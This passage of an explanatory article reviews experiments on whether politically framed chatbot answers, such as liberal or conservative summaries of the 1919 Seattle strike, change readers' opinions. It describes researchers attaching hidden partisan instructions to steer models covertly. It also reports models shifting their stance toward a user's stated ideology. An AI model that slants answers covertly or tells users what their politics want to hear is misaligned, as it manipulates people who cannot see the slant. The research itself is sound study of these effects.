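# Liberal and Conservative Prompting of Language Models and Its Effect on Readers' Political Opinions

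## The question and how opinion change is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write about one subject from many political points of view. A short instruction will make a model present an event as an American liberal or conservative would, without stating anything false. Social scientists run experiments to test whether reading such answers, or talking with a chatbot under such instructions, changes people's opinions. Most of this research comes from the United States, where "liberal" means left of centre (friendlier to trade unions, for example) and "conservative" means right of centre.

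Two people who ask a chatbot about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when some 65,000 workers walked off their jobs, might get different accounts. The first reads that the strike began with shipyard workers' wage grievances, that striking cooks and teamsters brought hot food to people who depended on restaurants, that hospitals kept getting their laundry, and that unarmed war veterans patrolled the streets to keep the peace. The second reads that the unions' central council refused to let the city's electric utility run at full capacity, that the mayor called the strike a Bolshevik action and threatened to have the National Guard run the utility, that national union officers disowned the walkout, and that it collapsed within days without winning the shipyard workers their raise.

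Both summaries are accurate, and every fact in them appears in an encyclopedia entry by Gold, *The Seattle General Strike of 1919*. There is no obvious neutral version to compare them with. The Civil Rights and Labor History Consortium at the University of Washington says in a single paragraph that the strike was a success in that it stayed peaceful and that it was not working as a sympathy strike. Anyone summarizing the strike in a page must decide how much space to give each verdict.

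Does the difference in emphasis change the two readers' opinions, for example on when strikes are appropriate? If so, how far does it move them compared with the answer the chatbot would have given without any political instruction? And does a shift of that size matter when millions of people put their questions to the same few models?

### Models, prompts and system prompts

A language model learns from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes an answer by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, based on everything already in the passage. The text that people give the model is called the prompt. When the prompt includes an instruction about point of view along with the question, that one line can influence the whole answer.

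Either the user or the company that runs the chatbot can write that line. The company can put it in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Other businesses build products on the same models and add their own instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which the company's models follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

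Outsiders can read only some system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, as publishing theirs, and recorded no transparency for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI began publishing after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, one of which led the chatbot to make racially charged statements. Even a published prompt may be incomplete. Anthropic posts one version of its core prompt, which covers some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) questioned Claude Fable 5.1, and its answers described rules for ending conversations that are not in the published text. A reader of the Seattle summary therefore often cannot check whether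 somebody asked for its emphasis.

Researchers give models two kinds of political instruction. A framing prompt makes a model present a subject from a liberal or conservative point of view through what it includes and emphasizes, without false claims. The two Seattle summaries could come from a liberal and a conservative framing prompt. An advocacy prompt makes a model argue for one side of a stated issue, such as a higher minimum wage. Without political instructions, a model gives its default answer, which can also lean liberal or conservative. This lean is called default slant.

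### The randomised survey experiment

Surveying people who already use a liberal-sounding chatbot would show little about whether it changed their opinions, because people choose sources they agree with. Researchers therefore use random assignment. They recruit perhaps two thousand people, a computer randomly assigns each person one of several texts, and everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment spreads liberals, conservatives and union members roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' average opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can conclude that the texts caused the difference.

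The protection lasts only as long as the groups keep all their members. If a liberal text irritates conservatives into skimming it, and the researchers then discard everyone who read too fast, the remaining group will be more liberal even though the text persuaded nobody. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, dealt with both dropout and exclusion in an experiment on how well people remember historical summaries. Of 2,410 recruits, 402 did not finish, but the researchers found no significant sign that the dropouts came disproportionately from any one group. They also excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a text, and got consistent results when they included them.

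An effect is measured against a baseline. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 participants in which the baseline was a mock page of search results without an AI summary. Karell and colleagues used Wikipedia because people who want to know about a strike in 1919 would plausibly end up there, though they did not regard it as unbiased and doubted that any source is. The choice of baseline changes the size of the measured effect. For example, a liberal summary might shift readers' opinions 0.2 points more than an encyclopedia article does, but only 0.1 points more than the model's default answer does, if the default also leans liberal. The first number is the effect of switching from an encyclopedia to a slanted chatbot, and the second is the effect of the instruction alone.

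Asking people for their opinions before and after they use a biased model does not isolate the effect of the bias, because opinions also change for other reasons. In an experiment in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants who used a control model, one without a partisan bias, became more favourable on average to policies that liberals tend to support, whatever their own party. One of the topics was the Lacey Act of 1900, an environmental law. The researchers suggest that a conservative may come to support it on learning that it also carries criminal penalties. Without a control group, a change that information alone can produce would have been attributed to the liberal model's bias. Support in the control group also rose so high that a liberal bias had little room to add to it. This ceiling effect may be one reason the liberal model's effect did not reach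 statistical significance.

Studies record opinions as numbers on a scale. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, scored answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) after people had read summaries of the Seattle strike and one other event. Other researchers use a slider from 0 to 100. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asks for agreement with a statement before and after a conversation with an AI, and counts movement from the starting side towards the midpoint of 50 as positive. Someone who goes from 30 to 40 scores +10, and so does someone who goes from 70 to 60, although they moved in opposite political directions. Someone who goes from 40 to 70 scores +30 but ends up further from the middle. This kind of score can show whether people became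 more moderate, but not whether they became more liberal. A control group is especially important here because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without a conversation in between.

The last safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers post a dated public plan of their outcomes and analyses before collecting data. A researcher who runs twenty tests of texts that have no effect should expect about one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold, and without a plan could report only that one. Researchers can still plan many tests, but readers can count them, and statistical corrections can make the threshold stricter to account for that number.

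### The units of an effect

The simplest measure is the difference between two group averages, in scale points. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, readers of liberal-framed summaries averaged 0.21 points more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. Answers to a single question come in whole steps, so this difference could mean that 21 readers in 100 moved one step to the left and the other 79 did not move, or that more than 21 moved left and some moved right.

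Points on different scales are not directly comparable, so researchers divide the effect in points by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. The result is a standardised effect called Cohen's d. Here the standard deviation was about 0.75 points, so an effect of 0.21 points gives a d of 0.21 / 0.75 = 0.28. The psychologist Jacob Cohen roughly labelled 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. But d also depends on how much participants' answers vary. If the participants had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.42, the same 0.21 points would have given a d of 0.5, even though their opinions had changed no more.

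For yes-or-no outcomes, the natural unit is the percentage point, though a headline may give the relative change instead. If support for a policy rises from 50% to 53%, it has risen by three percentage points, which is a relative increase of 6% because 3 is 6% of 50. A rise from 10% to 13% is also three percentage points, but a relative increase of 30%.

Odds ratios are the measure readers most often misread. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not, so 50% support means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 2.0 doubles the odds to 2, or two supporters for every opponent, which raises support by 17 points to 67%. It does not make support "twice as likely", which would mean a rise from 50% to 100%. The gain also depends on where support starts, since the same ratio raises support from 10% to 18% but from 90% to just under 95%.

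The table shows the same 0.21-point result in each of these units. The last three rows assume that opinions follow a bell curve, but answers on a five-point scale do so only approximately.

| Unit | Size of the same shift |
|---|---|
| Points on the scale from 1 to 5 | 0.21 |
| Share of the distance from one end of the scale to the other | about 5% |
| Cohen's d, with a spread of 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Place of the average reader among baseline readers | from the 50th percentile to the 61st |
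| Support for a policy that starts at 50% | up 11 percentage points; odds ratio about 1.6 |
| Support for a policy that starts at 10% | up 6 percentage points; odds ratio about 1.7 |

The same shift can be expressed as a twentieth of the scale or as eleven percentage points. The percentage is larger because most answers cluster near the middle of the scale, so a small shift moves many people across a dividing line there. By comparison, an actual rise of three percentage points from 50% corresponds to a d of only about 0.08. The average on a five-point scale does not show whether a real policy question has its dividing line where answers cluster, so the percentage rows show what the shift could amount to, not an observed change.

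These numbers are estimates, and a different sample of participants would have produced different ones. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With about 480 readers in each group and a spread of 0.75, the interval around 0.21 runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.31. With 50 readers in each group, it would run from −0.08 to 0.50, and the data would be compatible with no effect. In most papers, "statistically significant" means that the interval excludes zero. A statistically significant effect can still be small. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the press release on the history experiment, describes the effects as both statistically significant and slight.

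Studies that run for weeks need one more measure, the intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone assigned to the treatment, whether or not they use it. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to use a slanted chatbot for a month, and only 600 ever open it. If those 600 move by 0.20 points on average and the other 400 do not move, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.12 points. Researchers include all 1,000 because people who open the chatbot differ from those who don't (they may be younger, or more interested in politics), so comparing them alone with the full control group would lose the benefit of random assignment. The intention-to-treat effect is also more useful for predicting what happens when a company offers a product that many people will ignore. If assignment does not affect people who never open the chatbot, dividing 0.12 by the 60% who did gives the average effect on those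 who opened it, 0.20 points.

### Survey answers, lasting attitudes and votes

All of these units describe answers to a questionnaire, and in the history experiment people answered immediately after reading. Someone who has just read about volunteers feeding a city may answer with that in mind, without any settled change of view. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. To show a lasting change in attitude, researchers have to ask again days or weeks later. Repeated exposure, however, could build a small shift into a larger one. Daniel Karell, an author of the history experiment, raised that possibility in an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) and said that it would take further research to find out.

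Behaviour is even further removed from what these experiments measure. The search-summary experiment reports attitudes, behavioural intentions and support for policies as separate outcomes. It is right to separate them, because a person can think better of strikes without wanting a law to protect them, and can want the law without intending to do anything about it. A vote depends on opinions about many issues, as well as party loyalty and a judgement of the candidates, so a shift of a fifth of a point on one issue will leave most votes unchanged. Vote choice is also hard to observe. American voter files record whether a person voted but not for whom, so researchers have to ask in a survey.

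## What a liberal or conservative prompt changes in the text

A survey experiment can show that two texts left readers with different opinions, but explaining why requires knowing how the texts differed. The two accurate summaries of the Seattle strike differed in which events they reported and how much space they gave to each, which communication scholars call framing.

### Selection and emphasis

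Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some parts of a situation and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of these. Entman's example is American news about foreign affairs during the Cold War, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, judged them to be aggressors, and favoured American support for the other side.

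Accounts of the Seattle strike can differ in the same ways. In one, the problem is low shipyard pay, the owners caused it, and a raise would have solved it. In another, the problem is a paralysed city, radical union leaders caused it, and the remedy is to send in the National Guard.

Writers create emphasis by putting a fact first, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol, such as the war veteran or the Bolshevik. But Entman points out that readers can notice an obscure detail because it fits their beliefs, or miss a point the writer stressed. Finding a frame in a text therefore doesn't prove that readers adopted it. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) calls what a speaker emphasizes a "frame in communication" and what a listener considers important a "frame in thought." Opinion experiments test whether the speaker's emphasis changes what the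 listener considers important.

Druckman also distinguishes framing that changes the information from equivalency framing, in which two wordings are logically identical. Both Entman and Druckman recount an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it. A summary of the strike could use a similar pair of wordings. The Stranger's *Remembering the 1919 Seattle General Strike* (2026) puts the strikers at 65,000 of the city's 315,000 residents, so the summary could say that one resident in five walked out or that four in five did not.

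In emphasis framing, speakers draw attention to different considerations. Druckman cites research in which people tended to support more government spending on the poor when told it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when told it would raise taxes. These are different claims, though someone can believe both. Framing prompts mostly produce emphasis framing, since the two Seattle readers learn different facts.

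Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar criticize this broad use of the word "framing". They argue that emphasis framing changes the content of a message, so the concept overlaps with others, including persuasion. In the experiments, someone who learns from the liberal summary that strikers fed the city might have changed their mind after learning that fact from any source. An experiment that compares two summaries with different facts therefore can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of emphasis. To do that, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts and vary only their order and prominence. The distinction matters less for someone who wants to know whether a prompt changes opinions, because the prompt changes both the facts and the emphasis.

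### Where framing ends

Several other changes to a text can look like framing, and one answer can contain all of them.

| Change to the text | Example from an account of the Seattle strike |
|---|---|
| Framing | It opens with the strikers' food halls, or with the stopped streetcars |
| One-sided argument | It tells the reader that the workers were right to strike and collects reasons |
| False claim | It reports that the shipyard workers won their raise |
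| Tone | The owners "had the nerve to offer" a raise to skilled workers only, where a plainer text has "offered" |
| Agreement with the user | It praises the strike to a user who admires unions and criticizes it to one who dislikes them |

Published writing mixes these freely. The Stranger describes the strike as a protest against "rampant union-busting by wealthy corporation owners", which combines a choice of cause with a hostile tone. It also reports an event, the owners' offer of a raise only to skilled workers, and adds the claim that they meant to divide the union, which evidence could support or refute. Yet the same article includes the facts that shops closed and streetcars stopped. Entman warned journalists that a report can include scattered facts from the other side without challenging the frame that organizes the rest.

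Some texts fall on the boundary between framing an event and misleading the reader. Suppose a summary reports that strikers collected rubbish and opened food halls, and nothing else about daily life. Both details are true, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the city ran as usual. One way to classify such a text is to imagine telling the reader what it left out. The text was misleading if the reader would then give up a belief about what happened, and it framed the event if the reader would only weigh the same beliefs differently. Instructing a model not to make false statements therefore does not rule out false impressions, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence of the summary will find nothing to correct.

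Omission alone is weak evidence of slant, because a one-page summary leaves out nearly everything. The Civil Rights and Labor History Consortium, for instance, places the strike at the start of a period when strikes shut down the steel and coal industries and threatened unrest in a dozen cities. A summary that ends with the strike leaves this out without favouring either side, because a conservative could cite the later strikes as spreading disorder and a liberal could cite them as a sign that workers across the country had grievances. Omissions suggest slant when they consistently favour one side, as when a summary drops each fact that embarrasses the unions and keeps each one that embarrasses the owners.

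Even a text that gives two sides equal space can leave out a third. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between going to war soon and trying sanctions first, with war likely later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Counting the sentences given to each side would not have revealed this omission.

Loaded words are harder to classify. A model might call the same night of street violence a "riot" or an "uprising". These words are not equivalent in Druckman's sense, which requires the alternatives to be logically the same. "Riot" suggests disorder for its own sake, while "uprising" suggests a revolt against injustice. If the crowd both looted shops and had a political grievance, each word describes one true aspect of the night, and choosing between them is framing. If there was no violence, "riot" is a false claim. The Seattle strike stayed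 peaceful, so a summary that called it a riot would be wrong, even if it was meant to take a conservative point of view. Quoting the mayor's description of the strike as a Bolshevik action would be framing, but if the model repeated that description as fact, it would be making the disputed accusation itself.

### How researchers give a model a point of view

Language models learn from text by people across the political spectrum. When a prompt describes a speaker, the answer is more likely to contain words and concerns typical of such speakers. Researchers' prompts have ranged from giving the model a general outlook to telling it which side to take.

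Shu and colleagues used survey data to give OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of liberal or conservative "opinions". The model then summarized the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests of the Third World Liberation Front, which led universities to create Ethnic Studies departments. Because the model had to apply the opinions to a description of events, this design comes close to a pure framing prompt. For the default summaries, the researchers gave the model the role of a historian and teacher, without political opinions. They describe all the AI summaries as factually accurate.

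Liberal and conservative prompts may not slant a text equally strongly. Shu and colleagues suggest that the liberal instruction may have matched GPT-4o's existing lean while the conservative one worked against it. If so, a difference between the two texts' effects could come from both how well the model wrote them and how readers responded.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican and argue an assigned position on vaccine mandates, deportations, or whether American elections are rigged. Each persona argued both sides of each issue, so in some messages a Democrat made the case for deportations, using arguments that Democrats would find persuasive. The instruction is therefore an advocacy prompt with a partisan style added. This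 let the researchers test whether a message is more persuasive when it sounds like the reader's own party. They told the model not to reveal its party or mention liberals and conservatives, because earlier research had found that such party cues are themselves persuasive.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had participants chat with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. To maintain the model's slant throughout the conversation, the researchers attached a hidden instruction to every message the participant typed. The instruction gave the model a far-left or far-right political identity, specified which side to take, and told it to be brief and avoid party labels and the first person. On covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, the conservative model supported the idea and the liberal model opposed it.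 In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four areas. The conservative model favoured public safety and veterans' services, while the liberal model favoured schools and welfare.

Fisher and colleagues chose the identities by trial and error. They gave models differently worded instructions, asked them test questions on the study's topics, and read the answers for a clear bias that would not give away the experiment's purpose. They kept a wording that had a strong effect and a less obvious slant than the alternative.

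Fisher and colleagues told the control model to answer as a neutral American and, in the opinion task, to feel neutral about the topic. Its answers may therefore differ from the default answers an ordinary user would get.

### Checking that the slant took hold

A model may ignore a partisan instruction, refuse it or produce a caricature, in which case a null result would not be evidence about readers. Fisher and colleagues therefore checked their models with the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. The liberal and conservative models scored as intended, and the neutral model scored near the centre. The neutral model declined to take a stance on 76% of the items, compared with 6% for the conservative model and 0% for the liberal one. The instructions thus changed how often the model took a position as well as which positions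 it took, so the partisan and neutral chatbots that participants used may have differed in assertiveness as well as politics.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked readers which party the author of a message belonged to. When the author was GPT-4 role-playing a partisan, readers answered correctly only 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not represent each party's views accurately, or that its training may have reduced the variety of opinion within a party to a stereotype. Readers may also have noticed what the message argued for and missed its partisan style. Half of the combinations of persona and position went against the party's usual line, so a reader who guessed from the position alone would have been right about half the time. Whatever the reason, the experiment is a weak test of how a recognizably partisan voice affects readers.

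Because a questionnaire cannot show how a model's stated positions appear in conversation, Fisher and colleagues analysed the budget conversations. They had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each one, using a list of 23 techniques from research on online news. The techniques all three models used most often were appeals to values, appeals to authority, repetition and "consequential oversimplification", which means predicting that a choice will lead straight to a good or bad outcome.

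The researchers compared the models with a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if every model used each technique at the same rate. The statistic was 24.5 (p = .07), meaning that if the rates were the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, and it does not show that the models used the techniques at the same rates. The models also did not differ significantly on a second list of techniques.

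The frames differed when measured with a list of framing dimensions from research on news coverage (chi-square = 86.34, p ≤ .001). The conservative model differed more from the neutral one (52.07) than the liberal model did (16.92). The conservative model's text had more about security and defence and about health and safety, with phrases about "the safety of our citizens" and veterans' sacrifices. It also used the policy prescription and evaluation frame differently from the neutral model's text.

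Fisher and colleagues describe the liberal model less consistently. In their results, it differed most from the neutral model on fairness and equality and on economics. In their discussion, they say it used the frames of both economics and health and safety significantly more. The phrases they quote from it, about "a more equitable society" and "our most vulnerable residents", fit the fairness frame better than either of those.

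This is the best direct evidence here that partisan instructions work more through selection than through rhetorical tricks, but it has two weaknesses. First, the human check on GPT-4's labels covered only 5% of the conversations, or about 15. It found roughly 95% of the labels reasonable but, for the techniques at least, did not test whether GPT-4 had missed any. Second, the instructions partly determined the result, because a model told to seek more money for public safety will talk about safety whatever its ideology. The summaries by Shu and colleagues would allow a cleaner comparison, because their instructions did not give the model a budget to defend.

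### When the user's own words shift the answer

The vocabulary and assumptions in a user's question can slant a model's answer, even without a hidden instruction. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Framing the Narrative*, using a dataset called POLI-SHIFT. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored the stance of each answer on a five-point scale. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and three were closed commercial models.

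In one test, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers moved towards the side that tends to use the term, by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions. Changing the term reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed models. The researchers acknowledge that the paired terms may carry different presuppositions, as "riot" and "uprising" do. The test therefore shows that models follow loaded language, not that they react to rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

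Reversals were much more common when a model had to pick an option on a multiple-choice scale than when it wrote freely, as it would for an ordinary user.

| Models | Reversals in multiple-choice answers | Reversals in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Closed | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text figures are less certain because other language models scored those answers. For the open-weight models, the rate of switching in free text ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers.

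Assumptions in the question changed answers more than single words did. A question about immigration might mention pressure on public services in one version and economic growth in the other. Such premises moved answers by an average of 1.14 points. Part of that shift may come from models agreeing with the claim in the question without changing their position on the policy. Still, a user who asks why the Seattle unions held a city to ransom has already assumed that there was a problem and that the unions caused it.

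Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of the user. Answers moved towards the user's ideology when the biography included it. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight Chinese model. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Because of this agreement with the user (the last row of the table of neighbours above), two people can get different answers to the same question.

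POLI-SHIFT measures which side an answer takes, not which facts it includes or leaves out, so it is evidence about stance more than about framing. It did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. But it identifies a complication for experiments with live chatbots, in which participants choose their own words and can steer the model themselves. This was probably a minor problem at the start of the conversations in Fisher and colleagues' opinion task, because about 81% of participants began by simply asking what the topic was. Experiments with ready-made summaries avoid the problem because readers type nothing.

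## Opinion change after reading a slanted summary

The history experiment by Shu and colleagues used ready-made summaries, so participants could not steer the model, and everyone in a group read the same texts.

### Two events in four versions

The 1,912 participants resembled the US population in age, education, income and political ideology, among other traits. A computer assigned each of them to one of four sources: Wikipedia, GPT-4o's default answer, a liberal-framed GPT-4o summary or a conservative-framed one. They read about the 1968 student protests and then the Seattle strike, both from the same source. After each text they gave their opinions on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate or whether to use curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers on the five-point scale, where a higher number is more liberal, and averaged each person's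 scores across the two events.

Karell and colleagues explain how the team made the texts. Their study of factual recall and the opinion study appear to draw on the same people, since both report 1,912 participants, the same events and versions, and the same ethics approval number at Yale. (The recall paper's counts do not quite add up. If 115 fast readers are taken away from the 2,008 people who finished, 1,893 remain, but a gap of 19 people could hardly change the averages.)

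Karell and colleagues wrote the liberal system prompt using questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered each question as a liberal would. The conservative prompt had conservative answers. Each version used the same system prompt for both events, followed by a second message asking for the summary. They set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. They chose this method partly because anyone with access to a system prompt could copy it in a few minutes.

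For the Wikipedia version, the researchers trimmed the current articles to the length of the AI summaries, taking care to keep the core information. They then had ChatGPT write factual questions that a reader could answer from any of the versions, and checked the questions and summaries by hand. The versions therefore share a set of basic facts. This is decent evidence that each sentence in the slanted summaries was accurate, but the summaries could still have misled readers by leaving out other facts.

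Readers of the Wikipedia texts had an average opinion score of 3.47, slightly to the liberal side of the midpoint. The average was 3.57 for readers of the default summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones. Relative to Wikipedia, the standardised effects were 0.14 for the default summaries, 0.28 for the liberal ones and −0.13 for the conservative ones. All three effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, the liberal effect by a wide margin and the other two at the 5% level. Shu and colleagues got similar results when they analysed each event separately. The liberal summaries shifted readers of every political leaning, while the conservative summaries mainly shifted readers who were already conservative.

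### The same averages against a different baseline

The comparison with Wikipedia includes both the effect of switching to GPT-4o and the effect of the political instruction. Subtracting the average for the default answer leaves only the effect of the instruction.

| Version read | Average opinion | Compared with Wikipedia | Compared with the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
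| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | −0.10 |
| Default answer | 3.57 | +0.10 | – |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.10 |

(The rounded averages for the liberal framing and Wikipedia differ by 0.20. Shu and colleagues report 0.21, presumably because they rounded after subtracting.)

The liberal prompt's effect appears half as large when measured against the default answer instead of Wikipedia, and the conservative prompt's effect twice as large. With a spread of about 0.75 points, the standardised effects are roughly 0.13 for the liberal framing and −0.28 for the conservative one, almost exactly the Wikipedia result with the two sides swapped. Someone could therefore accurately quote the Wikipedia comparison to warn about liberal chatbots, or the default comparison to warn about conservative ones. The Wikipedia comparison is relevant to a school that replaces the encyclopedia with a slanted chatbot,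 and the default comparison to a company that adds an instruction to a chatbot it already runs.

The experiment is too small to show which prompt is stronger. With about 478 readers in each group, the 95% interval for the effect relative to the default is roughly zero to 0.2 for the liberal prompt and 0.11 to 0.31 for the conservative prompt. The conservative prompt's effect was 0.11 points larger, but the interval for that difference is about −0.05 to 0.27, so the two prompts could be equally strong. The liberal prompt's lead in the Wikipedia comparison is no more certain. Both rankings accurately describe the averages in this sample, but they are weak evidence about which prompt would have the larger effect in other samples.

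The average opinions of people who read the liberal summaries and people who read the conservative ones differed by 0.31 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, a comparison that does not depend on a baseline. That would put the average reader of the liberal summaries at the 66th percentile of those who read the conservative ones. This is the largest difference the experiment produced, and the relevant one for the two people who asked a chatbot about Seattle and received opposite accounts.

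The default column would also differ for another model or subject. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested newer tools on news articles and found that their summaries were mostly less slanted than the originals. On gender and diversity, however, 14% of politically neutral articles received a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. The further left the default summary leans, the less a liberal instruction can shift it and the more a conservative instruction has to.

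### How much of the effect is style

Karell and colleagues found that GPT-4o's summaries tended to have shorter sentences than Wikipedia's text and scored as easier to read on two standard readability formulas. If clearer prose itself affects readers' opinions, the comparison with Wikipedia mixes that effect with the effect of the frame.

Suppose GPT-4o's prose style by itself moved readers 0.05 points to the left. The default's political lean would then account for only 0.05 of its 0.10-point effect, and the liberal frame would account for 0.16 of its 0.21 points. The conservative frame's true effect would be −0.16 rather than −0.11, because it would have had to offset the leftward effect of the style. The comparisons among the three AI texts would not change, because the style's effect cancels out. This objection therefore matters most for the default's effect against Wikipedia and least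 for the 0.31-point gap between the liberal and conservative versions.

GPT-4o's readable style may have enlarged all the AI effects somewhat, because a clear text plausibly conveys its frame better, whatever the frame. There is no particular reason to think that short sentences make people more liberal. An extra group that read a GPT-4o rewrite of the Wikipedia article, with the same content but different prose, would have helped test the effect of style.

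Length is less of a concern because the team equalised it, but Karell and colleagues acknowledge that matching the texts may simplify how people encounter them in ordinary life. Few people who look up the Seattle strike on Wikipedia find an article cut to the length of a chatbot's reply. If the two papers describe the same people, participants also answered factual questions about each event, which may have made them read more attentively than someone idly asking a chatbot would.

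### What a tenth of a point amounts to

Shu and colleagues describe the move from 3.47 to 3.57 or 3.67 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a "somewhat liberal" one, as does Yale University's press release. On the scale, 3 means moderate and 4 means somewhat liberal, and all four averages lie between them. The description depends on rounding 3.47 down to 3 and rounding 3.57 and 3.67 up to 4. If the Wikipedia readers had averaged 3.27 and the default readers 3.37, the effect would have been just as large, but both averages would have rounded to 3 and the difference would not have been described as a change of stance.

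Karell called the effects modest in an interview with Dolan. Shu and colleagues add that the effects are similar in size to those in earlier research on AI messages written to persuade. That is surprising if one expects a neutral-looking summary to change opinions much less than an argument would, though it also reflects how little most single messages sway readers.

The choice of events probably contributed to the change in opinion. Karell told Dolan that the team picked little-known episodes because a short text would be unlikely to sway people who already had settled views of an event. Karell would have expected no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and had thought a null result quite possible even for Seattle. The experiment therefore shows how framing can affect readers when the summary supplies most of what they know about the subject.

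Yet the survey asked about present-day strikes and curricula, which many Americans have opinions on, rather than the 1919 strike. Karell and colleagues point out that they collected their data in the spring of 2024, during disputes over student activism and diversity programmes at universities, so the protests were especially topical. Reading about an unfamiliar event still shifted people's answers on current issues. The experiment had no later survey to show whether the shift lasted.

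Another limit is that each framing had only one summary per event. Several hundred people read each summary, so the estimates are fairly precise for those particular texts, but not for liberal framing in general. Another model, or the same one at a higher temperature, might have produced a blander or more tendentious account. The results held for each event separately, and GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events also tended to have a liberal framing. These findings only partly address the limit, because the researchers measured opinion change for only two events. They say the finding needs testing on other events, periods and subjects.

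### Facts learned and opinions changed

Karell and colleagues did not find that readers learned less from slanted text, so a knowledge test would not have exposed the slant.

Karell and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a web text by the University of Washington's labour historians, then answered factual questions. The ChatGPT readers did better, with a standardised effect of 0.48. The comparison favoured ChatGPT, because the researchers had taken the questions from the historians' text, given them to ChatGPT with the answers, and told it to cover them. They concede that this may have been a best case for AI.

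The second experiment, with 1,912 people, was fairer because its questions came from facts present in every version. The default summary's advantage over Wikipedia was again 0.48. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also scored higher than the Wikipedia readers. If anything, readers of the conservative summaries scored slightly higher than readers of the other two. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference.

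The effect on recall (0.48) was well above the effect on opinion (0.13 to 0.28), although the two scales measure such different things that the sizes are only loosely comparable. Both slanted versions improved recall of the same facts but moved opinions in opposite directions, so those facts cannot explain why readers of the liberal and conservative summaries ended up with different opinions. The difference must come from the rest of the text, including its emphasis and any facts that only one version mentioned.

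This removes an obvious safeguard for readers. A student who learned about the Seattle strike from the conservative summary would pass a quiz on it, probably with a better mark than a classmate who used Wikipedia, and would have no reason to suspect the source.

### Summaries at the top of a search page

The experiment with the Seattle summaries cannot separate the effects of emphasis and information, a problem that Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar raise about framing research in general. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, by Xu and colleagues, comes closer to separating them. In April 2025, 2,004 American adults looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic showed the same twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were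 neutral.

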